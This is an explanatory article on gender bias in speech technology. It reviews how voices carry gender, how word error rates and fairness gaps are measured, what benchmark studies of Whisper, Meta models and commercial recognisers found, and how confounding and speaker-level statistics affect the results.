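# Gender bias in speech recognition, emotion recognition and speech synthesis: what fairness benchmarks have found

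## What counts as gender bias in a system that hears or speaks?

Gender bias in speech technology is a systematic difference in how software treats people of different genders when it processes or produces speech. Most research concerns speech recognition, emotion recognition or speech synthesis.

Speech recognition turns a recording into text. People use it when they dictate a message, talk to a phone assistant or switch on captions. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), also lists legal dictation and aids for people who have difficulty typing or hearing.

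Emotion recognition also takes a recording but returns a label such as "angry" or "neutral". Call centres use it to flag unhappy callers, and researchers test it for monitoring mental health. Fairness work on emotion recognition uses criteria for labels, such as demographic parity (each group gets each label equally often) and equalised odds (among speakers with the same true emotion, each group gets each label equally often).

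Speech synthesis turns text into an artificial voice for assistants, audiobooks and screen readers for blind people. Cloning systems also take a short sample of a real person's voice and imitate it. There is no single correct recording to compare the output with, so listeners rate it, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers report the average, called the mean opinion score. Newer speech language models, which combine a speech-processing part with a language model, can do all of these jobs in one system.

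All of this software learns from training data, which consists of recordings, usually with transcripts or labels. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples closer to the intended use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test recordings with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems. Most current systems contain a speech encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers for later parts to use. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, each list holds 1,280 numbers.

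### How a voice carries gender

The most obvious cue is pitch, or fundamental frequency, which is how fast the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The male larynx grows much more at puberty than the female larynx, and men's folds end up about 16 mm long and women's about 10 mm (summarised in Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012, *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*). Longer folds vibrate more slowly, so average pitch is about 120 vibrations per second (hertz, Hz) for men and 200 Hz for women.

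Listeners also judge a speaker's gender from resonance, which is separate from pitch. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, much as the length of a pipe shapes its sound. Men's tracts average 18 cm and women's 15 cm, so men's resonances are lower and closer together, which makes their voices sound darker. Resonance is still present in whispered speech, which has no pitch because the vocal folds do not vibrate. *Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, one of which found that listeners judged gender in whispered speech largely from a resonance.

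Boys speak with lower resonances than girls well before puberty, when their vocal tracts hardly differ, so some of the difference must be learned rather than anatomical. Adults can also change their pitch and resonance at will. Cartei and colleagues asked 32 British speakers to read aloud normally, then as femininely and as masculinely as they could. On single vowels, the men's average pitch rose from 108 to 152 Hz in the feminine version, and the women's fell from 202 to 186 Hz in the masculine one. *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech* found that, even without such instructions, men who rate themselves as more feminine speak with a higher average pitch.

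How much women's and men's voices overlap depends on the acoustic feature being compared. He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, recorded 40 women and 40 men reading a passage in Mandarin. The typical pitch of the two groups differed by 97.5 Hz, about four standard deviations, which implies an overlap of only about 4% if both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The spacing of the resonances differed much less, by 0.75 to 2.07 standard deviations depending on the vowel, which implies an overlap of roughly 70% to 30% under the same assumption.

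Those speakers were about twenty years old and read aloud in a laboratory, which probably exaggerates the difference in pitch between women and men. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* found average pitches of 189 Hz for women and 123 Hz for men in recorded readings, but 171 and 133 Hz in phone interviews, a difference of only about one standard deviation. Non-binary speakers fell in between in both the readings and the interviews. Pitch also varies within every sentence. *Acoustic Measures of Brazilian Transgender Women's Voices* cites ranges of 60 to 260 Hz for men and 128 to 520 Hz for women, so speech at any moment between 128 and 260 Hz could come from either. Listeners do not necessarily hear a voice in the middle as ambiguous, because they also weigh other cues.

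Nobody can delete gender from a recording the way an editor can delete it from a sentence, by replacing "she" with "they" and leaving the other words intact. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, that the words and the speaker's identity, accent and emotion all share one continuous signal, and that attempts to remove one tend to damage the others. Lowering the pitch of a woman's recording doesn't remove gender, because her resonances and speaking style remain.

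Withholding the speaker's gender from the software does not help either, because the sound reveals it. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the output of the last layer of Whisper's encoder and found that they separated women's from men's speech relatively easily.

The same entanglement limits a popular test in which researchers convert a recording to a voice of another gender and check whether the system's answer changes. The conversion alters more than gender and leaves artifacts in the audio, which may themselves cause the answer to change.

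### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition compares the software's transcript with what the speaker said. Word error rate (WER) counts the wrong words, the missing words and the added words, and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (wrong + missing + added) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "please call my sister and tell her I am late", which is ten words, and the software returns "please call my mister and tell her I late". One word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. If the software had also added "very" before "late", the rate would be 30%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

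The measure gives every word the same weight. In the example, dropping "am" does the speaker no harm, while transcribing "sister" as "mister" may send the call to the wrong person, yet each error adds ten points. Scores also depend heavily on the material. For systems of around 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin give about 1.4% on clearly recorded English audiobooks, 5.8% on phone calls between strangers and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones.

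The gender gap in speech recognition is women's error rate minus men's, so a positive gap means a higher error rate for women. A single overall error rate does not show this gap. If women speak half the words in a test and the software gets 6% of theirs wrong and 4% of men's, the overall rate is 5%.

### Worse service and stereotyping

Gender bias in these systems can mean worse service, where a system makes more errors for one group, or stereotyping, where it ties a gender to a role or trait. Lin and colleagues classify the harms of worse service as "allocative", because people lose access, time or money, and those of stereotyping as "representational", because it affects how others see a group.

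A well-documented case of worse service comes from speaker verification, a related task in which software checks whether callers are who they say they are. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) revisits a 2013 challenge for such systems on mobile devices. All 12 entries did worse for women than for men, and the error rate for women was on average 49% higher. The explanation at the time was that the training set had two men for every woman, and the gap was not investigated further. Mexico uses this type of technology to let pensioners prove by phone that they are still alive. The challenge did not test that service, but a similar gap there would affect women who depend on the payment.

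Users who get worse service can also be blamed for it. Attanasio and colleagues quote a voice-technology expert on in-car systems who thought many of the problems would go away if female drivers sat through lengthy training: "Women could be taught to speak louder".

A system can stereotype without making errors. Lin and colleagues report a 2025 study by Kuan and Lee on synthesis systems that receive a text prompt with no instruction about the speaker. The systems tended to choose voices that fit occupational stereotypes, such as a female voice for a "nurse" prompt. If every clip is clear and natural, neither word error rate nor a mean opinion score would reveal this pattern. Voice assistants that companies shipped with female voices by default and scripted as helpful are another example. The harm comes from hearing the same association repeatedly, and it is much harder to measure than a rejected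 phone call.

Lin and colleagues describe a standard under which the assigned voice should not depend on gender-typed job words at all. This is stricter than allowing a system to choose the likelier gender, such as a female voice for a nurse because most nurses are women. One reason to prefer the stricter standard is that a system that always chose the likelier gender would give every nurse a female voice, even though some nurses are men.

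Unequal error rates and gender stereotyping need separate tests. More recordings of women in the training data may well lower a speech recogniser's error rate for women, but they would not stop a synthesis system from pairing nurses with female voices.

### Where the gender labels come from

Any comparison between groups needs to know who belongs to which, and researchers get this from the speakers, from listeners or from software.

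Most researchers prefer to ask speakers their gender. Attanasio and colleagues used three multilingual benchmarks, two of which, Common Voice (recordings that volunteers donate to Mozilla) and Fleurs, have labels based on speakers' own answers. The labels for the third, a set of European Parliament speeches called VoxPopuli, come from the parliament's website. The weakness of self-report is that speakers can choose only from the options they are given. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, audited six English datasets that researchers use, or are likely to use, for fairness tests. Three offered only "male" and "female". Common Voice offered "transgender" as an alternative to both, so a transgender woman could select "female" or "transgender" but not both.

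Speakers with a label outside the cisgender binary (cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth) made up 1.44% of the roughly 5,600 people in one dataset, and another had only one among its 122 speakers. The other four datasets had none, including Common Voice, which has 94,911 speakers. Meta's Fair-Speech dataset attracted some non-binary speakers, but its creators left them out because there were too few to give reliable results. Datasets without these labels may still include such speakers, since declaring such an identity in a public dataset carries risks.

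An earlier release of Common Voice let speakers give their gender as "Other", and Attanasio and colleagues analysed recordings from this group in five languages. The group's error rates ranged from 2% lower than men's to 53% higher, and most of the differences were to its disadvantage. Attanasio and colleagues reasonably call the analysis exploratory, since they had only 8 to 86 recordings per language.

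If speakers were not asked their gender, listeners can guess it from their voices. This works on old recordings, but it measures perceived gender. In the studies that Rosi and McGettigan reviewed, listeners often rated transgender women's voices as more masculine than those of cisgender women, and some studies found that transgender and non-binary listeners judged voices differently from cisgender ones. Perceived gender may still be the better variable for some purposes, since a recogniser processes the sound of a voice without access to the speaker's gender identity. It becomes a problem when a paper reports perceived gender as gender identity, or the reverse.

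The cheapest option is a classifier, software that labels a voice's gender automatically, usually as either male or female. Lin and colleagues count the resulting misgendering of transgender and non-binary people as a harm in itself. Misgendering can also distort a measurement. If the classifier labels low-pitched women as male, it removes from the women's group some of the speakers whose voices might matter most to the result. Researchers studying synthetic voices have little choice but to use a classifier, because there is no speaker to ask.

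Many speech datasets have no gender labels. In *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020) examined the 66 speech corpora, in 33 languages, hosted on the free platform OpenSLR in November 2019. Of these, 24 (36.4%) gave no information about speakers' gender. For seven more, they filled in the numbers by hand, partly by listening to recordings, often in languages they did not know. They concede that this meant relying on their own stereotypes of male and female voices. They found no mention of non-binary speakers in any of the corpora.

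| Corpora | Number | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with usable counts | 47 | 3,050 | 3,022 | 50.2% |
| Speech recorded for the corpus | 41 | 1,782 | 1,596 | 52.8% |
| Speech that existed anyway (talks, audiobooks) | 5 | 1,268 | 1,426 | 47.1% |
| The same, without LibriSpeech | 4 | 67 | 143 | 31.9% |
| Corpora for speech recognition | 12 | 2,523 | 2,615 | 49.1% |
| Corpora for speech synthesis | 10 | 124 | 70 | 63.9% |

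The near-perfect balance at the top is partly due to LibriSpeech, a large audiobook corpus whose creators deliberately evened out the numbers of women and men. Without LibriSpeech, men outnumber women two to one in speech that wasn't recorded for a corpus. That ratio rests on only 210 speakers, though it agrees with what the researchers who reported it had found earlier in French broadcasts. The surplus of women in synthesis corpora fits the practice of giving voice assistants female voices.

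The number of speakers may also be the wrong measure, because a model learns from hours of speech. Only five corpora stated speaking time by gender. In the corpora where Garnerin and colleagues could count utterances, women were 52% of the speakers but produced 34% of the utterances. Three corpora accounted for the entire imbalance. For the biggest recognisers, neither OpenAI (Whisper) nor Meta (the multilingual model SeamlessM4T) has published the gender make-up of the training data.

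## Do speech recognisers make more mistakes for women or for men?

Whether speech recognisers make more mistakes for women or for men depends on the recogniser, the language and the kind of speech in the test. Even two editions of the same dataset can produce opposite results. *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy, 2024) lists seven earlier studies in which software recognised women better, four in which it recognised men better, and three with mixed results or no reliable difference. Recognisers have done better on women more often than many people expect, given how little of women's speech some training sets contain.

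### Early tests on English and French

Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005), in *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, compared recognisers' error rates on women's and men's speech, using 20 hours of American English and French that included prepared broadcast speech and spontaneous telephone conversations. Error rates were lower for women in both languages and both kinds of speech, by between 0.7 and 7%.

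The best-known result of the following decade was the opposite. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, found that the captions had a reliably higher word error rate for women than for men. She used videos from an internet craze in which people film themselves reading a list of words that sound different from region to region, such as "caramel", "pajamas" and "route". She sampled eight women and eight men from each of five places (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland) and checked the captions by hand to calculate an error rate for each of the 80 speakers. Her analysis allowed for the year of each video, because the captions had improved over the five years in which people uploaded them. The gap was widest among speakers from New Zealand and New England, and women did not do reliably better in any of the five places.

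A list of single words is a hard test because a recogniser normally uses neighbouring words to choose between similar sounds, and this list provided no useful ones. Eighty speakers is also a small sample. The result somewhat surprised Tatman, because two earlier studies had found lower error rates for women.

Her next study, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), tested YouTube's captions again, along with Microsoft's Bing Speech, on speakers of four American dialects. Neither system had a reliably different error rate for women and men. YouTube's error rates did differ reliably by dialect and by race, so the study could detect group differences. One possible reason the gender gap did not appear is that the study covered only American dialects, which left out New Zealand, where one of the widest gaps had been.

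Google had by then disputed the original finding. In a reply that The Daily Dot printed, it objected to the small sample and cited its 2015 paper, in which its recogniser had a 10% lower word error rate for women than for men. Google was evaluating its own product in that paper. Together, the three results give little reason to think that YouTube's captions were generally worse for women, though they may well have been worse for some women reading word lists.

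Women were at a clearer disadvantage in French broadcasts. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of radio and television, almost all of it prepared speech such as news. Women had only 23% of the speaking time there. The researchers then tested the system on 70 hours of other broadcasts with 1,268 speakers, a harder set that included spontaneous talk and accented French from African radio.

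When each speaker was scored once per episode, the average word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The medians were closer, at 29% for women and 25% for men. A good part of the gap in the averages therefore comes from speakers whom the system transcribed very badly, more of whom were women.

The gap varied between programmes. Women had the lower average error rate on some shows, such as *La Place du Village*, and men did on others, such as the radio programme *Le Masque et la Plume*. Garnerin and colleagues then separated "anchors", such as presenters, who accounted for more than 1% of both the speaking turns and the speaking time in a show, from occasional speakers, such as guests, who fell below 1% on both. The median error rate among anchors was 21% for both women and men, but the average among occasional speakers was 49.0% for women and 38.6%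 for men.

### Meta's test on unscripted conversation

*Towards measuring fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), by researchers at Meta, describes a much larger test, on American English, that had the opposite result. The test used Casual Conversations, a collection of short videos in which about 3,000 paid participants talk without a script and state their own age and gender. Cutting out the interviewers left 573 hours of speech.

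They tested four recognisers on it. One was trained on LibriSpeech, the gender-balanced audiobook corpus, and another on 14,000 hours of social media videos with human transcripts. The other two were trained on more than two million hours of such videos, most with machine-made transcripts, and differed mainly in size.

| Recogniser | Women | Men | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 31.8% | 37.1% | 60.0% |
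| 14,000 hours of video | 11.9% | 16.3% | 31.8% |
| Two million hours of video | 8.5% | 11.3% | 24.0% |
| Two million hours of video, larger model | 7.5% | 9.9% | 21.6% |

All four recognisers made more errors for men. The researchers checked whether this could be an accident of who took part by recalculating the difference for 1,000 random redraws of the speakers, and it was statistically reliable for every recogniser. The gap was 5.3 percentage points for the worst recogniser and 2.4 for the best, but the relative gap was larger for the best. Men's error rate was about 17% higher than women's with the audiobook recogniser and about 32% higher with the largest video model.

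The researchers fine-tuned two of the video models on 248 hours of Casual Conversations to make them familiar with this kind of conversation. This cut the error rates for both men and women but left the relative gap between them largely unchanged. On the test recordings, men's error rate had been 45% above women's for one model and 37% above for the other, and afterwards it was about 42% above for both.

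Meta AI's blog post about the work, *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* (2022), adds that Meta's products did not use the four recognisers. The company had therefore built them for the test, and the result does not show how well its products recognised users' speech at the time.

### Many languages at once

These studies all covered English or French. Attanasio and colleagues tested two freely downloadable recognisers, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 19 languages. They used recordings of people reading sentences aloud from Common Voice and Fleurs, and European Parliament speeches from VoxPopuli, where they could use 11 languages.

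Error rates differ a great deal between languages, so the researchers expressed the difference between women's and men's error rates as a percentage of men's. A value of 10 means that women's error rate is 10% higher than men's, and −10 means that it is 10% lower. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of recordings from women and men so that the larger group would not dominate.

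Whisper and SeamlessM4T both did better for women on average in Fleurs and VoxPopuli, but not in Common Voice, where some languages had wide gaps against women and others against men. SeamlessM4T was closer to equality in Fleurs, where most of its gaps lay between −10 and 11. Gaps were smaller in VoxPopuli than in the read sentences of the other two datasets, and the two recognisers had similar gaps there for most languages, including German, French and Spanish. This surprised Attanasio and colleagues, who had expected free speeches to vary more than read sentences. The gaps may be smaller partly because speakers in the European Parliament are practised and use a similar formal style.

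van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard (2024), in *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models*, ran a broader search for gaps. They tested the Whisper models and MMS, a family of Meta models for more than 1,400 languages, on Common Voice and VoxPopuli, and made 651 comparisons in all. The gap between women and men was statistically reliable in 29% of the cases. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so many of these gaps are real, but in most cases there was no reliable gap at all.

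The breakdown by direction is 11% "negatively for women, 17% for men", which most likely means that men had the higher error rate in 17% of all cases. The results by age support this reading, because the gaps were largest among young speakers, and young men were the most affected group.

The error rates that van Zee and colleagues list for Whisper on Common Voice are higher for women in some languages and for men in others. Women had the higher rate in Portuguese (53.2% against 48.7%), Turkish (77.0% against 69.3%) and Greek (89.9% against 75.2%). Men had the higher rate in English (33.9% against 31.2%), Dutch (52.5% against 48.4%) and Danish (82.2% against 77.2%). In Italian the rates were nearly the same, at 52.6% for women and 52.7% for men. A recogniser that gets half the words wrong is of little use to anybody, so these figures are better evidence of the gap's direction than of how well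 a good system serves its users.

The direction of the gender gap can also vary within a language. Van Zee and colleagues found no gender gap overall in Whisper's results for 1,829 Spanish speakers. When they split the speakers by dialect, gaps appeared in every variety except perhaps that of Spain. When they also split them by age, the worst results were for Mexican women under 40, Andean men under 40, and women in their sixties who spoke River Plate Spanish. Groups this narrow contain few speakers, and comparing enough of them will turn up some large differences by chance. Still, the lack of an overall gap in Spanish does not rule out gaps within particular groups of speakers.

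### Speakers who chose neither "female" nor "male"

There is little evidence on people of other genders. In the Casual Conversations results above, three of the four recognisers had error rates for the "other" group roughly twice those for men, but this group contributed only about 12 minutes of speech, against 312 hours from women and 249 from men. Participants spoke for about 11 minutes each on average, so the "other" results may come from a single person. Meta AI rightly says that the data are insufficient for any conclusion.

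Attanasio and colleagues had somewhat more data for their exploratory analysis of Common Voice speakers who had selected "Other" as their gender. The table shows the relative gap in error rate between this group and men for each language and recogniser. A positive figure means a higher error rate for the "Other" group.

| Language | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 5% | 53% |
| German | 37% | 17% |
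| English | 0% | 39% |
| Spanish | −2% | 11% |
| French | 5% | −0.5% |

The two recognisers' results differ sharply in places. In English, Whisper had no gap, while SeamlessM4T made 39% more errors for the "Other" group than for men. The recordings came from the same small pool, so the speakers' voices alone cannot explain the difference. With so few speakers, one person with a poor microphone could change a figure a lot. The results justify collecting more data but are not enough to estimate a typical gap.

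### Recognisers of the mid-2020s

Many newer recognisers process sound with a speech encoder and then use a full language model to write the transcript. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these with three Whisper models and wav2vec 2.0, an older system that uses no language model. All nine are available for download. The test used about 43,000 English recordings from a recent edition of Common Voice and from Fair-Speech, Meta's dataset of people in the United States reading the same prompts aloud.

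| Recogniser | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.9% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Whisper small | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Whisper medium | 13.7% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
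| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 2B | 10.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 10.1% |

On Common Voice, seven of the nine recognisers made slightly more errors for women and two had equal error rates for both. Only wav2vec 2.0 had a gap above one percentage point. On Fair-Speech, all nine made more errors for men, whose error rates were 1.3 to 2.4 times as high as women's. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate on Fair-Speech, got about 31 words in a thousand wrong for women and 68 for men there, but had no gap on Common Voice.

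Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the identical prompts in Fair-Speech reveal an effect of the voices themselves, which the mixed sentences in Common Voice hide. That is possible, but the gender figures pool speakers of all ethnic groups, and all nine recognisers had their highest error rates for Black speakers. If Black speakers made up a larger share of the men than of the women, some of the apparent gender gap would reflect race or dialect.

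The Common Voice results also differ from those of van Zee and colleagues, who found that Whisper made more errors for men in English. The two teams used different editions of Common Voice, which keeps growing. The gaps were small in both studies, at most three percentage points for any Whisper model, and gaps of that size can evidently reverse when the speakers change.

Raes and colleagues tested the five sizes of Whisper, from tiny to large, on Dutch speech. Their Common Voice test used about 50,000 recordings from 133 women and 502 men. The tiny model made slightly more errors for women (51.4% against 49.8%), and the other four made more for men. The difference was statistically reliable only for the two most accurate models, medium (7.9% for women and 8.8% for men) and large (6.7% and 7.4%).

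They also tested the models on almost 37 hours of Dutch public broadcasting, where they inferred each speaker's gender from clues such as names. The results for the medium model, which had the lowest error rates, depended on the type of programme:

| Type of programme | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| News and politics on television | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| Comedy, children's programmes and informal talk shows | 36.0% | 31.2% |
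| Radio | 20.6% | 33.1% |
| All | 22.3% | 28.2% |

All five models made more errors for women on the informal television programmes, by 4.8 to 8.7 percentage points, and more errors for men on news, politics and radio. However, none of these differences was statistically reliable for the medium model, and there were only four radio shows. The largest model's broadcast results are hard to believe, because it got 69% of the words wrong overall, compared with 27% for the medium model. Raes and colleagues suspect that the largest model was too complex for the task, though a technical fault in processing long recordings seems at least as likely.

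Whether people are conversing or reading aloud does not consistently predict whether recognisers do better for women or men. Attanasio and colleagues cite several studies of conversational Dutch and English in which women had lower error rates, and women also had lower error rates in Casual Conversations. But women had higher error rates in the Dutch informal programmes and among the occasional speakers on French radio and television. In Fair-Speech, participants read prompts aloud, and every recogniser did better for women.

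More accurate recognisers do not reliably have smaller gaps between women and men. Van Zee and colleagues found that the relative gap tended to grow with model size, even though larger models were more accurate overall. The Dutch Common Voice results show the same pattern, with a relative gap of about 3% for Whisper's base model and about 11% for the medium one. On Fair-Speech, the gap instead shrank as the models got larger. Men's error rate was 80% higher than women's with Whisper small, 42% with Whisper medium and 33% with Whisper large-v3.

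### Commercial services

Independent researchers cannot download and inspect the models behind commercial speech recognisers, but they can send recordings to these services and score the transcripts. A Stanford team tested five commercial recognisers this way in 2020. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*, the systems misunderstood 35% of the words of Black speakers and 19% of those of white speakers, and error rates were highest for African American men. Georgia Tech describes a more recent study of dialect and gender that similarly concluded that men of colour, particularly Black and Latino men, could be at the highest risk of recognition errors. In that study, speakers of African American English got their best results from Whisper.

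Both studies suggest that gender matters in combination with race and dialect. An average for all men would understate the high error rates for Black men because it would include the lower rates for white men.

Microsoft has also assessed its own speech recognition service, with advice from outside sociolinguists. Its *Speech-to-text fairness information* describes tests on benchmark recordings from people of different ages and genders but gives no error rates for women or men. In *Use cases for Speech to text*, a separate document for customers, the company writes that it tests each version to make sure it performs "without a large gap" and that more detailed fairness results are "coming soon".

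Microsoft gives no number for "large gap", although it does set one for overall accuracy. It considers a new model for release only if the model's word error rate is at least 5% lower, in relative terms, than that of the model it would replace. A vendor that reports on itself also chooses the recordings, the groups and the threshold, so its assurance carries less weight than a published table that others could try to reproduce.

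Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's newest recogniser had the lowest average word error rate of the systems compared across 60 languages in Fleurs, but it doesn't break the results down by gender. Doing so would take little extra work, because the recordings in Fleurs already have gender labels.

| Study | System | Data | Group with more errors |
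|---|---|---|---|
| Adda-Decker and Lamel | Recognisers for American English and French | 20 hours of broadcasts and phone calls | Men |
| The Daily Dot, quoting Google | Google's recogniser | Google's own test, 2015 | Men |
| Tatman | YouTube captions | Word lists, 80 speakers, five dialects | Women |
| Tatman and Kasten | YouTube captions, Bing Speech | Four American dialects | No reliable difference |
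| Garnerin and colleagues | Recogniser trained on French broadcasts | 70 hours of French broadcasts | Women, but not among anchors |
| Stanford News | Five commercial recognisers | Black and white American speakers | Black men |
| *Towards measuring fairness in Speech Recognition* | Four Meta models | Casual Conversations, 573 hours | Men |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Whisper, SeamlessM4T | Fleurs and VoxPopuli | Men on average |
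| Attanasio and colleagues | Whisper, SeamlessM4T | Common Voice, 19 languages | Women or men, depending on the language |
| van Zee and colleagues | Whisper, MMS | Common Voice and VoxPopuli, 651 comparisons | Usually no reliable difference; otherwise men more often than women |
| Raes and colleagues | Five sizes of Whisper | Dutch Common Voice | Men, reliably so for the two largest models |
| Raes and colleagues | Five sizes of Whisper | Dutch news, politics and radio | Men |
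| Raes and colleagues | Five sizes of Whisper | Dutch informal television | Women, but not reliably |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Nine downloadable models | English Common Voice | Women by a small margin, or neither |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Nine downloadable models | Fair-Speech | Men |

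## How can a gender gap in recognition be measured reliably?

Studies disagree about whether recognisers are less accurate for women or for men, partly because researchers calculate the gap differently and because the women and men in a test often differ in more than gender. Many tests also have too few speakers to settle the question, even when each speaker made many recordings.

### Absolute and relative gaps

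Researchers report the gender gap either in percentage points or relative to a reference error rate. Attanasio and colleagues use men's rate as the reference:

relative gap = 100 × (women's error rate − men's error rate) / men's error rate

A relative gap of 10 means 0.2 percentage points if men's error rate is 2%, and 2 points if it is 20%.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders, as they did when Meta tested recognisers on its Fair-Speech dataset (Veliche et al., 2024).

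| Recogniser | Women | Men | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta model trained on transcribed videos | 6.76% | 12.06% | −5.30 | −44% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.86% | 7.91% | −4.05 | −51% |

The Meta model has the wider gap in percentage points, but Whisper has the wider relative gap. People who correct transcripts by hand will care mostly about the gap in points, because it shows how many extra corrections they have to make. Per 1,000 words, the Meta model makes 53 more errors for men than for women, and Whisper makes 41 more. The relative gap is more useful for comparing languages. Readers can calculate either gap if a study publishes both groups' error rates.

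Relative gaps from different papers may also have different denominators. The 2021 paper *Towards measuring fairness in Speech Recognition* divides by women's error rate, which was lower, while Veliche and colleagues divide by men's, which was higher. By the 2021 method, the Meta model's 44% gap would be 78%.

Averaging relative gaps across languages tends to overstate women's disadvantage slightly. If women's error rate is twice men's in one language and half of men's in another, the relative gaps are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, although the error rates differ by a factor of two in both languages, in opposite directions.

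A gap between groups can widen even when recognition improves for every group. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared bias measures on Dutch recognisers for age and non-native speakers, but not gender. Adding artificially altered copies of the training recordings lowered error rates on speech addressed to a machine for all five groups of speakers. The rates fell most for native-speaking teenagers, who already had the lowest rate, so the other groups' average distance from them grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points.

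Attanasio and colleagues suggest measuring instead how many recordings are transcribed well enough to use. If transcripts with an error rate above 20% count as unusable, Whisper fails about equally often on women's and men's Dutch recordings in Fleurs. Of the Arabic recordings, it fails on 40% of women's and half of men's, but this difference disappears if the threshold is raised to around 40%.

### Confounding

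Suppose that a recogniser gets 4% of women's words wrong when they read aloud and 18% when they converse, and that men's rates are 5% and 20%. Women do better on both kinds of speech. Now suppose that the test contains mostly conversation from women and mostly reading from men:

| | Reading | Conversation | Total errors | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4% of 2,000 words | 18% of 8,000 words | 80 + 1,440 = 1,520 | 15.2% |
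| Men | 5% of 8,000 words | 20% of 2,000 words | 400 + 400 = 800 | 8.0% |

The pooled error rate is 7.2 percentage points higher for women than for men, entirely because the two groups had different mixes of read and conversational speech. If each group's words had been half read and half conversational, the error rates would have been 11% for women and 12.5% for men. The kind of speech is a confounder here, meaning that it affects the error rate and differs between the groups. Age, dialect, recording quality and vocabulary can also be confounders.

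Even mild confounding can make a significance test find a gap that doesn't exist. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, simulated two groups whose error rates were identical apart from a nuisance factor that raised errors by about 11% in the recordings where it occurred. When the factor occurred in 60% of one group's recordings and 40% of the other's, a simple comparison found a significant gap 12% of the time, rather than the 5% expected by chance. With a split of 90% and 10%, it found one 83% of the time.

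One remedy is to discard recordings until the groups match, but this wastes data, and sometimes no good match exists. Liu and colleagues proposed a regression that keeps all the recordings.

### A regression with a term for each speaker

Their method, mixed-effects Poisson regression, models the number of errors in each recording:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + gender term + speaker term + terms for other factors

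A Poisson distribution describes counts that have no fixed maximum. It suits word errors because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said, so there can be more errors than words spoken. A Poisson regression that includes the logarithm of the number of words spoken compares errors per word. It can also include any other factor the dataset records, such as age or the kind of speech.

The gender term gives the gap on a logarithmic scale, so it has to be converted back to a ratio of error rates. If the term is 0.10 higher for women than for men, women's error rate is e^0.10 ≈ 1.105 times men's, or about 10.5% higher, with the other factors held equal. A difference of zero means equal rates. When the regression is fitted to the invented figures above with a term for the kind of speech, women's error rate is 0.88 times men's, compared with 1.9 times in the pooled rates.

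Each person has their own speaker term, which accounts for whatever makes them easier or harder to transcribe than others of the same gender. The regression assumes that these terms follow a bell curve centred on zero. Without them, it would count fifty recordings of one woman with a hoarse voice as fifty independent pieces of evidence about women.

The same reasoning applies to the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Researchers draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. If they draw single recordings, nearly every new set contains nearly every speaker, so the interval reflects little of how the gap would vary with different people. They should instead draw speakers and include all of each speaker's recordings.

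Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, measured how much this matters when comparing two recognisers. They simulated 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30, much as if 100 people had each made 30. When errors within a block were fairly strongly correlated, 95% confidence intervals built by resampling single recordings contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 96%.

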